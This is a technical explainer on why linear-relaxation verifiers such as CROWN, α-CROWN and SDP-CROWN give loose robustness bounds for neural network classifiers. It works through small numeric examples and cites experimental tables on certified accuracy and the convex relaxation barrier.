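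On this network, tighter bounds took longer to compute, except that β-CROWN was the slowest verifier but not the tightest. α-CROWN averaged 2.5 seconds per image, the new method averaged 21 seconds without branch and bound and 43 seconds with it, and β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds.

The contrast is starkest in the second row, where α-CROWN certifies nothing on a network whose true robust accuracy is at least 96.5%. In the last row, the best verified accuracy equals the upper bound from attacks, so the true robust accuracy on those images is exactly 84.5%. Chiu and colleagues took that network from a group trained to have small Lipschitz constants, and SDP-CROWN was already fairly tight on that group.

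Loose bounds can also distort comparisons between networks. The table compares CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4, which have the same architecture, at a radius of 32/255. β-CROWN certifies 12.5% of images on each, while SDP-CROWN certifies 5.5 points more on CNN-A-Adv4. The new method with branch and bound certifies 7 points more on CNN-A-Adv, and the attack also fails on more of that network's images. The true robust accuracy is between 49% and 63.5% for CNN-A-Adv and between 42% and 53% for CNN-A-Adv4. These ranges overlap, so even the tightest results do not prove which network is more robust.

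### Reading a margin curve

Verified accuracy depends only on whether each bound is positive. To show how large the bounds are, Chiu and colleagues also plot the average certified lower bound against the ℓ2 radius, with one curve for each method and another for the PGD upper bound. Each point is the average over 180 margins, one for each of the nine wrong classes on each of 20 images.

At radius zero, the perturbation set contains only the original image, so every curve should start at the ordinary margin. The curves stay fairly close at small radii, but the α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN curves then fall much faster than the new method's. The differences are largest on networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constants. At any radius, the vertical distance between the PGD curve and a verifier's curve is an upper estimate of that verifier's average gap.

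Chiu and colleagues label the point where each curve crosses zero as the average radius the method certifies. This is only approximately right, because the zero of an average curve generally differs from the average of the individual zeros. For example, the bounds 4 − ε and 1 − 2ε on two margins reach zero at radii of 4 and 0.5, which average 2.25. The average of the two bounds is 2.5 − 1.5ε, which reaches zero at about 1.67.

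Averaging over the wrong classes also makes the crossing overstate the radius that can be certified for a single image. When the nine bounds average zero, at least one of them is zero or negative, so the verifier cannot certify the image at that radius. The crossing is useful for ranking methods on one network, but it does not guarantee a radius for any particular image.

The gap matters most at radii where the PGD curve is still above zero. Once an attack has found an adversarial example, even a tight bound cannot certify the image at that radius. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) makes this point and counts certificates for 1,000 correctly classified images on a small MNIST network. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, 774 images survived the attack. The paper's tightest method certified 762 of them, leaving 12 undecided,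 while CROWN certified 45 and left 729 undecided. At a radius of 1.5, 471 images survived the attack. The tightest method certified 411 of them, and CROWN certified one.

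## Where does the gap come from?

All the error in a backward pass comes from unstable neurons, where a line replaces the nonlinear activation function. The error introduced at each of these neurons depends on its pre-activation bounds l and u, and the rest of the network affects how much of that error reaches the margin.

### The error at one neuron

The chord meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies furthest above it at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the chord has height

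u|l| / (u + |l|)

This height is between 0.5 and 1 times the smaller of u and |l|, so a neuron that barely crosses zero adds little error. The lower line αz, by contrast, is exact at zero. Its largest error is the larger of α|l|, at z = l, and (1 − α)u, at z = u.

| l | u | Chord | Lower line, α = 0 | Lower line, α = 1 | Lower line parallel to chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
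| −1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −0.1 | 3 | 0.097 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.097 |

Fast-Lin uses the parallel line, which makes the errors at the two ends equal and so has the smallest possible maximum error. CROWN instead minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. For the neuron in the second row, it picks α = 1, which raises the maximum error from 0.75 to 1 but reduces the area from 1.5 to 0.5.

Researchers also differ in how they measure a neuron's error. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the largest vertical distance between the upper and lower lines, which is zero for a stable neuron. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the area between the lines and the ReLU. Neither measure equals the loss in the margin, because the pass for one margin uses only one of the two lines, and the loss depends on where along that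 line the minimum falls.

### From neurons to the margin

In a network with one hidden layer, the margin is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant. Write c_i for the weight on neuron i. Replacing that neuron's ReLU with a line lowers the margin by |c_i| times the line's error. Now take the input x̃ at which the linear lower bound is smallest. The true margin is at most the network's margin at x̃, so the gap is at most the total error at x̃, and therefore

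gap ≤ Σ_i |c_i| e_i

Here e_i is the largest error of the line used for neuron i. It is 0 if the neuron is stable. Otherwise, it is u_i|l_i|/(u_i + |l_i|) if c_i is negative, and the larger of α_i|l_i| and (1 − α_i)u_i if c_i is positive.

In the two-neuron example, each chord can be too high by up to 1, so the formula allows a gap of up to 2. The actual gap is 1. Both errors reach 1 together only at the original input (0, 0), where z₁ = z₂ = 0, the real margin is 2.5 and the linear bound is 0.5. But the linear bound reaches its minimum on the edge x₁ = 1, where the errors always add up to 1. At (1, 0), both neurons have input 1 and each chord is ½ too high. At (1, 1), one chord is exact and the other is 1 too high.

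The formula can be much further off than that. Suppose the margin is 100 minus the sum of ReLU(x_i) over 100 separate input coordinates, each between −1 and 1. The true margin is smallest when every x_i = 1, and every chord is exact there, so the gap is zero, even though the formula allows a gap of 50.

### Three overlapping causes

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness: the verifier relaxes each layer over a box, it computes pre-activation bounds recursively, and it loses a little tightness at every unstable neuron.

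The box is the set of all combinations of values that the pre-activation bounds allow. In the example it includes z₁ = z₂ = 2, which would require x₁ = 2. The pairs that can really occur satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, a diamond with half the area of the box. If the lines had to hold only over the diamond, the constant in the sum of the two chords could drop from 2 to 1. The lower bound on the margin would then be 1.5 − x₁, with a minimum of 0.5, the true margin. The entire gap in this example therefore comes from using the box. Salman and colleagues note, however, that the backward pass accounts for how neurons vary together when it bounds later layers, which is why x₂ cancelled. It leaves out that dependence only when it sets the lines within a layer.

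The error compounds through recursion because loose lines in one layer widen the pre-activation bounds of the next, which makes the lines there looser too. In the earlier example, a second-layer neuron has input v = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Its real range is 0.5 to 2.5, so it is always on and needs no relaxation. The backward pass puts the lower end at −0.5, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. At v = 0.5, the lowest value the input can actually take, the chord is then 1/3 above the true output, an error that comes entirely from the first layer.

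The looseness of IBP's bounds compounds even without ReLUs. Applying the example's linear step twice turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), with values between −2 and 2, but IBP gives −4 to 4. Ten such pairs of steps would make its ranges 1,024 times too wide. A backward pass gets the exact range because it multiplies the matrices together before computing bounds.

Fixing an unstable neuron as on or off makes it linear and removes the error it introduces, which is the basis of branch and bound.

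These causes overlap, so the gap cannot be divided among them. In the example, replacing the box with the diamond removes the whole gap while both neurons remain unstable, and fixing both neurons would also remove it. Salman and colleagues do not try to divide the gap, but one of their MNIST networks rules out compounding, because it has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and its pre-activation bounds are therefore exact. They trained it on adversarial examples and tested it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An exact solver certified 69% of the test images, while Wong and Kolter's bound certified only 32.5% and the best possible lines only 40%.

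The remaining 29 points come from the box. In a one-layer network the margin is linear in the neurons' outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region around it. A relaxation that used the smallest convex region around the whole layer's true behaviour would therefore be exact. The triangles describe that region only if each neuron can vary separately.

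### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues divide the looseness into geometric loss and functional loss. Geometric loss arises when the verifier replaces the set of pre-activation values a layer can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is not the best one available over that larger set.

α-CROWN has no functional loss by this definition, because some choice of slopes always makes the minimum of its linear bound over the box equal to the minimum of the ReLU expression over the box. In the example, both minima give a margin of −1.5, at the impossible corner z₁ = z₂ = 2. This test is fairly weak because it compares minima over the box, whereas the verifier minimises over real inputs, where other slopes may do better.

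Geometric loss is especially large for ℓ2 changes because the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) illustrates this with the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1, where the true minimum is −√2 ≈ −1.41. Chords that hold over the surrounding square give the lower bound −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, whose minimum on the disc is −1.71. A bound that has to hold only on the disc can keep the same slopes and raise the constant from −1 to −0.71, which brings its minimum up to the true value.

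For balls centred at zero, *SDP-CROWN* proves that boxing makes this constant at most √n times too large, which is a large factor in high dimensions. For example, on a ball of radius 1, the outputs of 784 ReLUs, one for each pixel of an MNIST-sized input, add up to at most 28, but the chords give an upper bound of 406. Boxing enlarges a stretched set less. If an ellipsoid is long in one coordinate direction and thin in the others, boxing it hardly increases its greatest distance from the centre.

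An ℓ∞ perturbation set is already a box, so enclosing it in a box adds no extra points at the input. Extra points appear after the first weight matrix, which turned the square of inputs in the example into a diamond.

A smaller enclosing set helps only if the lines are adjusted to fit it. Chiu and colleagues found that their earlier SDP-CROWN, which uses ellipsoids as well as boxes, could still have functional loss when an ellipsoid was not centred at zero, because it took its slopes from α-CROWN. On networks trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constants, freeing the slopes raised the margin bound on average, and a better enclosing set raised it further. On networks with small Lipschitz constants, the simple enclosing ball already fitted well, so the better set added almost nothing once the slopes were free. The new method's margin bounds were only slightly higher than SDP-CROWN's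 on these networks, though it certified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more of the images.

Looseness compounds across layers in this scheme too. Even if a verifier applies a layer's weights exactly, it applies them to the oversized set it computed for the previous layer.

### What theory predicts about radius and width

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound on the gap for networks with one hidden layer. They assume exact pre-activation bounds and a verifier that uses the whole triangle, so that its lower side is the ReLU itself. Their proof compares each relaxed neuron at the relaxation's worst input with the real neuron at the network's worst input. If these two inputs are at most D apart, the neuron's input z_i differs between them by at most ‖w_i‖D, where w_i is the neuron's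 row of weights and ‖·‖ is the dual norm. With s_i as the smaller of ‖w_i‖D and u_i, the result is

gap ≤ Σ_{c_i<0} |c_i| u_i (s_i + |l_i|)/(u_i + |l_i|) + Σ_{c_i>0} c_i s_i

Since s_i is at most u_i, the right-hand side never exceeds Σ|c_i|u_i.

The journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2025), takes D to be the diameter of the perturbation set. This is always large enough, but it makes the refinement useless for unstable neurons. One allowed input puts the neuron at l_i and another puts it at u_i, so ‖w_i‖D is at least u_i + |l_i|. So s_i is always u_i, and each unstable neuron contributes its full |c_i|u_i. In the two-neuron example the bound is 4, four times the actual gap.

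Anderson and colleagues also give a simpler formula for the case where the two worst inputs nearly coincide, which they expect to be common in practice. Setting D to zero leaves

Σ_{c_i<0} |c_i| u_i|l_i|/(u_i + |l_i|)

which is 2 in the example. In fact the formula needs no such assumption. The argument above, which evaluates the real network at the relaxation's own worst input x̃, proves it for a perturbation set of any size. Neurons with positive coefficients drop out because the lower side of the triangle is exact.

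The formula also shows how the error grows with the radius. Suppose a first-layer neuron has input z₀ at the original image, and its input can move by up to r = ε‖w_i‖ either way. The chord's largest error is zero until r exceeds |z₀|, and after that it is

(r² − z₀²) / (2r)

With z₀ = 1 and ‖w_i‖ = 10, the neuron is stable up to ε = 0.1. The error is 0.75 at ε = 0.2 and 1.9 at ε = 0.4. At large radii the error approaches r/2, so it grows in proportion to ε.

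Width alone predicts little about the size of the allowance, which also depends on the coefficients c_i. Each unstable neuron adds one term, so doubling the number of similar neurons doubles the allowance if the coefficients stay the same size, but leaves it unchanged if they halve.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) proves that parallel lines must have at least a certain average error. The result covers the lower bound on one neuron's output, with no bias and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The guaranteed error grows with the ℓ∞ radius ε, the length of the weight row, and how evenly the weights are spread. For 784 equal weights and a row of length 1, the average error at ε = 0.1 is at least 1.2. If the same length is concentrated in a single weight, the result gives no positive bound until ε exceeds 1. The error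 is specific to the parallel line, because a flat lower line (α = 0) would give the exact minimum for every unstable neuron in this setting.

### What theory predicts about depth

For deeper networks, Tang adds up the errors layer by layer. Let a_{k,i} be the coefficient that the backward pass places on the output of neuron i in layer k. With parallel lines,

gap ≤ Σ_k Σ_i |a_{k,i}| u_{k,i}|l_{k,i}| / (u_{k,i} + |l_{k,i}|)

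where the sum runs over the unstable neurons. Depth adds terms to this sum, and compounding makes the later terms larger by widening l and u. The coefficients on early layers also pass through more weight matrices, which may magnify or shrink them. Like the one-layer formula, this one assumes that every line errs by its maximum at the same input, and it too gives 2 in the example. In a deep network that assumption has to hold across all the layers at once, so the formula has even more room to overstate the gap.

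Tang describes a "phase transition" with depth in a family of networks where every layer has d neurons, all biases are zero, and all weights are 1/d^p. IBP computes the pre-activation bounds. Each additional layer multiplies the error by d^(1−p). For d = 100, the error shrinks tenfold per layer when p = 1.5 and grows tenfold when p = 0.5.

This is weaker evidence about depth than it seems. The first layer's outputs and the weights are never negative, so every later neuron is always on and adds no error of its own. The later layers rescale the first layer's error and the network's output by the same factor, so the gap relative to the output is the same at every depth.

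Tang also proves that continuing the backward pass to the input, instead of stopping at an intermediate layer, can lower the bound by an arbitrarily large amount.

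## How much can better-chosen lines tighten the bound?

At an unstable ReLU, the verifier's only real choice is the slope α of the lower line, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The upper line should always be the chord, because any other line that stays above the ReLU at both ends of the range also lies above the chord. Good slopes close the whole gap on some networks and none of it on others. For verifiers that relax each neuron separately, there is also a proven limit on how tight any choice of lines can make the bound.

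### Why the closest line can be the wrong one

CROWN picks the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. A network with a single neuron is enough to show how this can go wrong. Its input x ranges over [−1, 2], and its margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.25

The term −0.5x comes from a skip connection, which carries the input past the neuron to the output. The margin equals 0.25 + 0.5x when x is positive and 0.25 − 0.5x when x is negative, so the true minimum margin is 0.25, at x = 0.

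The ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with αx:

m(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.25

The right-hand side is lowest at x = −1 if α is above 0.5, and at x = 2 if α is below 0.5.

| Slope α | Area between line and ReLU | Largest error of the line | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 (Fast-Lin) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 1 (CROWN) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |

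The slope α = 0.5 gives the exact true margin, even though its line leaves more area than Fast-Lin's or CROWN's. All four lines pass through the ReLU's corner at x = 0, where the true margin is smallest, so all four bounds are exact there. If a bound has a nonzero coefficient on x, it drops below 0.25 elsewhere in the range. At α = 0.5, the line cancels the skip connection, so the bound is constant at 0.25.

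The best slope therefore depends on the rest of the network. It would be 0.9 with a skip connection of −0.9x, and 0 with no skip connection. The neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u are the same in all these cases, so a rule based only on them gives the same slope, which cannot be the best in every case. For the same reason, one neuron may need different slopes for the margins against different rival classes.

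CROWN's rule is still a reasonable default. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin's parallel lines on 100 test images, using one randomly chosen rival class per image. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's average certified radius was 19% larger for ℓ1 changes, which add up the absolute changes in all coordinates, and 21% larger for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, it was 26% larger for all three. The radii were small on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ∞ average was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN.

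Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the lower line with a parabola. In the one-neuron example, the parabola (x² + x)/3 meets the ReLU at −1, 0 and 2 and stays below it in between. It gives a bound of 0.229, which is tighter than the bound from either fixed rule but looser than the one from the best line. Parabolas are harder to use in deep networks, because the verifier can minimise the resulting quadratic directly over the inputs only if the network has one hidden layer. With more layers, it has to stop at an intermediate layer and take the worst case over the intervals there.

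### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, start from a quick heuristic choice and then repeat four steps:

1. Run the backward pass and compute the lower bound L.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises L.
4. Set any slope that has fallen below 0 back to 0, and any slope above 1 back to 1.

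In the one-neuron example, L = 0.75 − α for slopes α above 0.5. CROWN uses α = 1, which gives L = −0.25. Lowering α by 0.2 raises L to −0.05, and a second step of 0.2 raises it to 0.15, which is enough to certify the margin. A third step of the same size overshoots to α = 0.4, where L drops to 0.05.

Every slope between 0 and 1 keeps the line below the ReLU, so L is a valid lower bound after every step, even one that overshoots. The verifier can stop as soon as L is positive, or keep the highest value found so far. Gradient ascent may miss the best slopes, but that only makes the bound looser.

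The slopes also affect the margin bound indirectly, through the pre-activation bounds of later layers. In the two-neuron example, the second-layer neuron has input v = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Suppose the margin is 2.6 − ReLU(v). The true range of v is 0.5 to 2.5, so the true margin is 0.1. The chords put the lower bound on v at −0.5 whatever the slopes are, but the upper bound is 4.5 with CROWN's choice of α = 1 for both first-layer neurons and 2.5 with α = 0.

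| Choice of slopes | Upper bound on v | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN's rule throughout | 4.5 | −1.9 |
| Best slopes in the margin's own pass only | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Best slopes in both passes | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the chord for v still ends at (4.5, 4.5), so its height at v = 2.5 is 2.7 instead of 2.5. In the third row, the chord ends at v = 2.5, where it is exact, and the bound equals the true margin. α-CROWN can reach the bound in the third row because each pre-activation bound is also computed by a backward pass, so the gradient of L includes the effect of the slopes on u as well as their direct effect on the margin.

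Xu and colleagues tested the method inside a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits neurons into on and off cases and needs a new lower bound for each case. They used three CIFAR-10 networks with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. In each instance, the verifier had an hour to prove that one given wrong class could not outscore the correct class within an ℓ∞ radius. The baseline, BaBSR, computed its bounds with a linear programming solver. The new verifier ran on a graphics processor, so it could bound hundreds of cases in one batch. The table gives average times in seconds, with the instances for the Base network grouped by how long BaBSR took.

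| Verifier | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes not optimised | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes and batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Without optimised slopes, the new verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, because its bounds were so loose that splitting made little progress. Optimising the slopes made it 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR without batches, and 4.5 to 44 times faster with batches. On the Deep network, the share of instances that ran out of time fell from 54% to 1.6%. Hardware explains part of the difference, since BaBSR's solver ran on one processor core. But Xu and colleagues report that their verifier was still much faster when it too was limited to one core.

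These results are from 2020 and concern ℓ∞ changes. In more recent ℓ2 tests by Chiu and colleagues, α-CROWN without splitting certified at most 5% of the images on each of six networks, so optimising the slopes is sometimes far from enough.

### Lines for smooth activations

Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh leave more freedom in choosing the lines than ReLU does. If the curve bends only one way over the range, one line is the chord, but the other can be a tangent at any point in the range. That point is a free parameter, like α for ReLU. If the curve bends both ways, the verifier can choose a tangent point for each of the two lines.

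Most verifiers choose lines by area, as CROWN does for ReLU. Paulsen and Wang explain in *LinSyn* (2022) that the ideal lines would minimise the width of the network's final output range. That width depends on every neuron at once, so designers settle for a measure at a single neuron.

This shortcut can fail for smooth functions too. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons whose inputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, as in the two-neuron ReLU example. Both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the task is to prove that one output always exceeds the other.

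| Lines | Slope | Distance between upper and lower line | Bounds on the difference of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area | 0.204 | 0.055 | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| Tangents at the two ends | 0.105 | 0.34 | 0.177 to 5.817 |
| Found by gradient search | mixed | varies | 0.307 to 5.693 |

The end tangents are about six times as far apart as the least-area lines, but they prove the property when the least-area lines don't. The end tangents are flatter, so the linear bound on the output varies less across the inputs, and here this outweighs the extra distance from the curve. The gradient search gets an even better bound by mixing the two kinds of line.

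Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared three existing tools, each with its own rule for "tight" lines, on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 of them and DeepCert on the other 7, and the two never differed by more than 3%. The tool that did better also tended to have narrower pre-activation bounds in the later layers.

The phrase "provably tightest" in the paper's title covers two properties. A choice of lines is *network-wise tightest* if no other choice gives any output a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound. For networks with one hidden layer, one can look for such lines with a gradient search over the tangent points. For deeper networks the problem is non-convex, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm.

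They therefore define a second property that is easy to compute. A pair of lines is *neuron-wise tightest* if the upper line meets the curve at the top of the input range, the lower line meets it at the bottom, and each line has the smallest area between it and the curve that this condition allows. Such lines never widen the neuron's output range. If the input range includes enough of both bends, the lines are the tangents to the curve at the two ends.

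The main theorem shows that neuron-wise tightest lines are also network-wise tightest when all weights after the first layer are non-negative and, in the first layer, all the weights on any one input coordinate have the same sign. Every neuron then reaches its highest value at the same input, so errors at different neurons can combine only in ways that some actual input produces.

This guarantee has two limitations. For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, IBP also gives the exact range of each output of such a network, because the maxima it adds up occur at the same input. The theorem also treats the outputs separately, whereas a margin is the difference of two outputs. Merging that difference into the last layer usually creates negative weights, which violate the theorem's condition. On networks that meet the conditions, the paper's tool NeWise certified radii up to 251% larger than those of the three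 earlier tools. On convolutional networks, the improvement reached 122%.

Another problem is that nobody may have worked out lines for newer activation functions, such as Swish, x · sigmoid(x). The library auto_LiRPA bounds Swish in two steps, first the sigmoid and then the product. On the range [−1.5, 5.5], this gives the lower line −0.15x − 0.495, which is −1.32 at x = 5.5, where Swish is 5.48. Much of this looseness arises because the second step treats x and sigmoid(x) as partly independent, although both depend on the same x.

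Paulsen and Wang's tool LinSyn instead bounds the function as a whole. It samples points on the curve, uses a linear program to find a close-fitting line, and shifts the line by an estimate of the largest violation between the samples. A solver then checks the line over the whole range, and LinSyn adjusts it if the check fails. The process usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. The final output ranges were often 2 to 5 times narrower than auto_LiRPA's.

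### The convex relaxation barrier

For ReLU networks with given pre-activation bounds, the best choice of lines gives a lower bound equal to the minimum of a linear program in which each unstable neuron's output may lie anywhere in its triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that a large family of methods cannot exceed this value.

The family includes both primal and dual methods. Primal methods relax the network and then minimise the margin over the relaxed version. Dual methods assign a Lagrange multiplier to each equation that links one layer's values to the next, and search for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. A dual method can keep the ReLU exact instead of relaxing it, but this does not improve the best bound it can reach. The theorem shows that, with the same pre-activation bounds, the triangle program, its dual, and the dual of the exact network all have the same optimum.

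The reason is short. Once the prices are fixed, the dual problem splits into a separate small problem for each neuron, which is to minimise

μz − λ·ReLU(z) over z between l and u

where μ and λ are the prices for that neuron. This expression is linear in the pair (z, ReLU(z)), so it has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph as over the triangle around it. Relaxing the neuron to its triangle therefore changes nothing, whatever the prices. The same argument works for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate windows, each with its own convex region in place of the triangle.

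CROWN, Fast-Lin and α-CROWN all produce allowed solutions of the dual problem, so none of them can give a bound above its optimum. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the one-neuron example, the barrier equals the true margin of 0.25, and a slope of 0.5 reaches it. In the original two-neuron example with ε = 1, the barrier is −0.5, which is 1 below the true margin. CROWN already reaches this barrier, so better lines can't improve the bound. Getting past the barrier requires another method, such as bounding several neurons together or splitting into cases.

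### Which linear program α-CROWN can beat

Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program. This is consistent with the theorem because the barrier depends on the pre-activation bounds. A linear programming solver must treat these bounds as fixed, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. Most verifiers at the time computed them with a fast, loose method and solved only the final program exactly.

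In the example with margin 2.6 − ReLU(v), CROWN's upper bound on v is 4.5. With that bound, the linear program gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, the same as the best slopes give in the margin's own pass. α-CROWN lowers the upper bound on v to 2.5 and gets 0.1, as does a new linear program built with the bound of 2.5.

Xu and colleagues plot the same pattern over 200 steps of gradient ascent. A linear program built on unoptimised pre-activation bounds gives a much higher lower bound than the unoptimised backward pass, but α-CROWN soon overtakes it. A second linear program, built on α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds, is slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

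The highest bound in the family comes from solving two linear programs for each neuron, to find its lower and upper bounds, and then one for the margin. α-CROWN cannot give a higher bound than this. Both methods have exact bounds in the first layer. In the second, each α-CROWN pass gives a feasible dual solution to the corresponding linear program, so the program's bounds are at least as tight. Tighter bounds shrink the triangles, so the linear programs for the third layer have constraints at least as tight as α-CROWN's. The same argument applies to each later layer and then to the margin.

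In practice, approaching this ceiling quickly can matter more than reaching it. Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of its entry. The team did not use linear programs to tighten bounds, because α-CROWN can outperform a typical linear-program verifier when it optimises the pre-activation bounds as well. On networks where an exact mixed-integer solver was fast enough, the team used it to compute as many pre-activation bounds as time allowed, and used α-CROWN for the rest. This combination can get past the barrier because exact pre-activation bounds can be tighter than any the triangles provide.

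### How far the best lines go in practice

To find where the barrier lies on real networks, Salman and colleagues computed the fully tightened version. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 linear programs per image. If each program takes ten seconds, a single processor would need more than 11 days for ten images. The researchers spread the work over 1,000 machines, and the whole study took more than 22 CPU-years.

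The first experiment measured certified robust error, the share of test images that a method fails to certify, or 100% minus the verified accuracy. The table gives percentages of test images for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Fast pass" is Wong and Kolter's backward pass, with slopes fixed at u/(u − l). The exact solver's column shows a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

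| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Error found by attack | True error, from exact solver | Best lines | Fast pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 6.06 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
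| Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Wong and Kolter's bound, 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

On the normally trained network, NOR-MLP-B, at a radius of 0.03, the best possible lines reduced the certified error only from 75.85% to 65.70%. The true error is between 20.37%, the share of images on which attacks succeeded, and 48.67%, the upper bound from the exact solver. The relaxation itself therefore accounts for at least 17 percentage points of the remaining certified error. The best possible lines removed between 18% and 37% of the fast pass's excess over the true error.

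The barrier is more severe in some cases than in others. On the adversarially trained network at 0.03, the best lines removed 36% to 44% of the excess. On the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound at 0.3, they removed about 95% of it and came within 0.32 points of the true error. However, that network is of limited use because it misclassifies 39% of the test images even without perturbation.

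A second experiment measured certified radii on ten images per dataset. It included an intermediate version, which keeps the fast pass's pre-activation bounds and solves only the last linear program exactly. These are some of the average ℓ∞ radii on MNIST:

| Network and training | Fast pass | Exact last program | Best lines | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
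| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| Deep convolutional, normal | 0.0061 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 |
| Nine hidden layers of 500, adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |
| Small convolutional, Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |

In the first four rows, the best lines increased the certified radius by 17% to 43%, but the PGD estimates were still 1.5 to 5 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 2 times the certified one for every kind of training. The last row's 5% gain is no larger than the tolerance of the search that found the radii, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

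The middle columns also help explain why α-CROWN optimises the pre-activation bounds. On the normally trained deep network, solving the last program exactly added only 0.0003 to the radius, and tightening the earlier layers' bounds added another 0.0023. In each of the first four rows, at least two thirds of the improvement came from tighter pre-activation bounds.

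## When does the lower bound equal the true margin?

A lower bound that equals the true margin is the best a verifier can compute. If the bounds against all rival classes are exact, the verifier certifies every robust input, and the certified radius equals the input's true robustness radius.

A lower bound can certify a given radius without equalling the true margin, as long as the gap between them is smaller than the true margin. As the radius approaches the largest safe one, the true margin shrinks towards zero, so the gap has to shrink with it.

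### An exact linear bound always exists

For every network and perturbation set, the constant function equal to m*, the minimum margin over the set, is an exact linear lower bound. Its input coefficients are all zero, it never exceeds the margin on the set, and its minimum is m*. So linearity alone does not make a bound loose.

In the two-neuron example at ε = 1, the constant 0.5 is exact. The earlier bound 1.5 − x₁, whose lines had to hold only over the diamond, is also exact.

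An exact linear bound can still lie far below the margin at most inputs. At (0, 0), for example, the margin is 2.5, while the bound 1.5 − x₁ equals 1.5 and the constant bound equals 0.5. An exact bound only has to equal the margin at the worst input x*, where the margin is m*. The bound cannot be above m* there because it is valid, and it cannot be below m* because m* is its minimum.

The hard part is finding m* and proving that it is the minimum. With one hidden layer and a box of inputs, the margin is linear in each region where no neuron switches, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of one of these regions. The two-neuron example has five such points, the four corners of the square and its centre. The margins there are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so m* is 0.5.

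*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses this fact to solve small problems exactly. A block of 32 ReLUs with three inputs has 32 switching planes and six box faces, and at least three of these 38 planes meet at each corner. The solver tries all 8,436 triples. With ten inputs, it would have to try about 16 billion sets of ten planes, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

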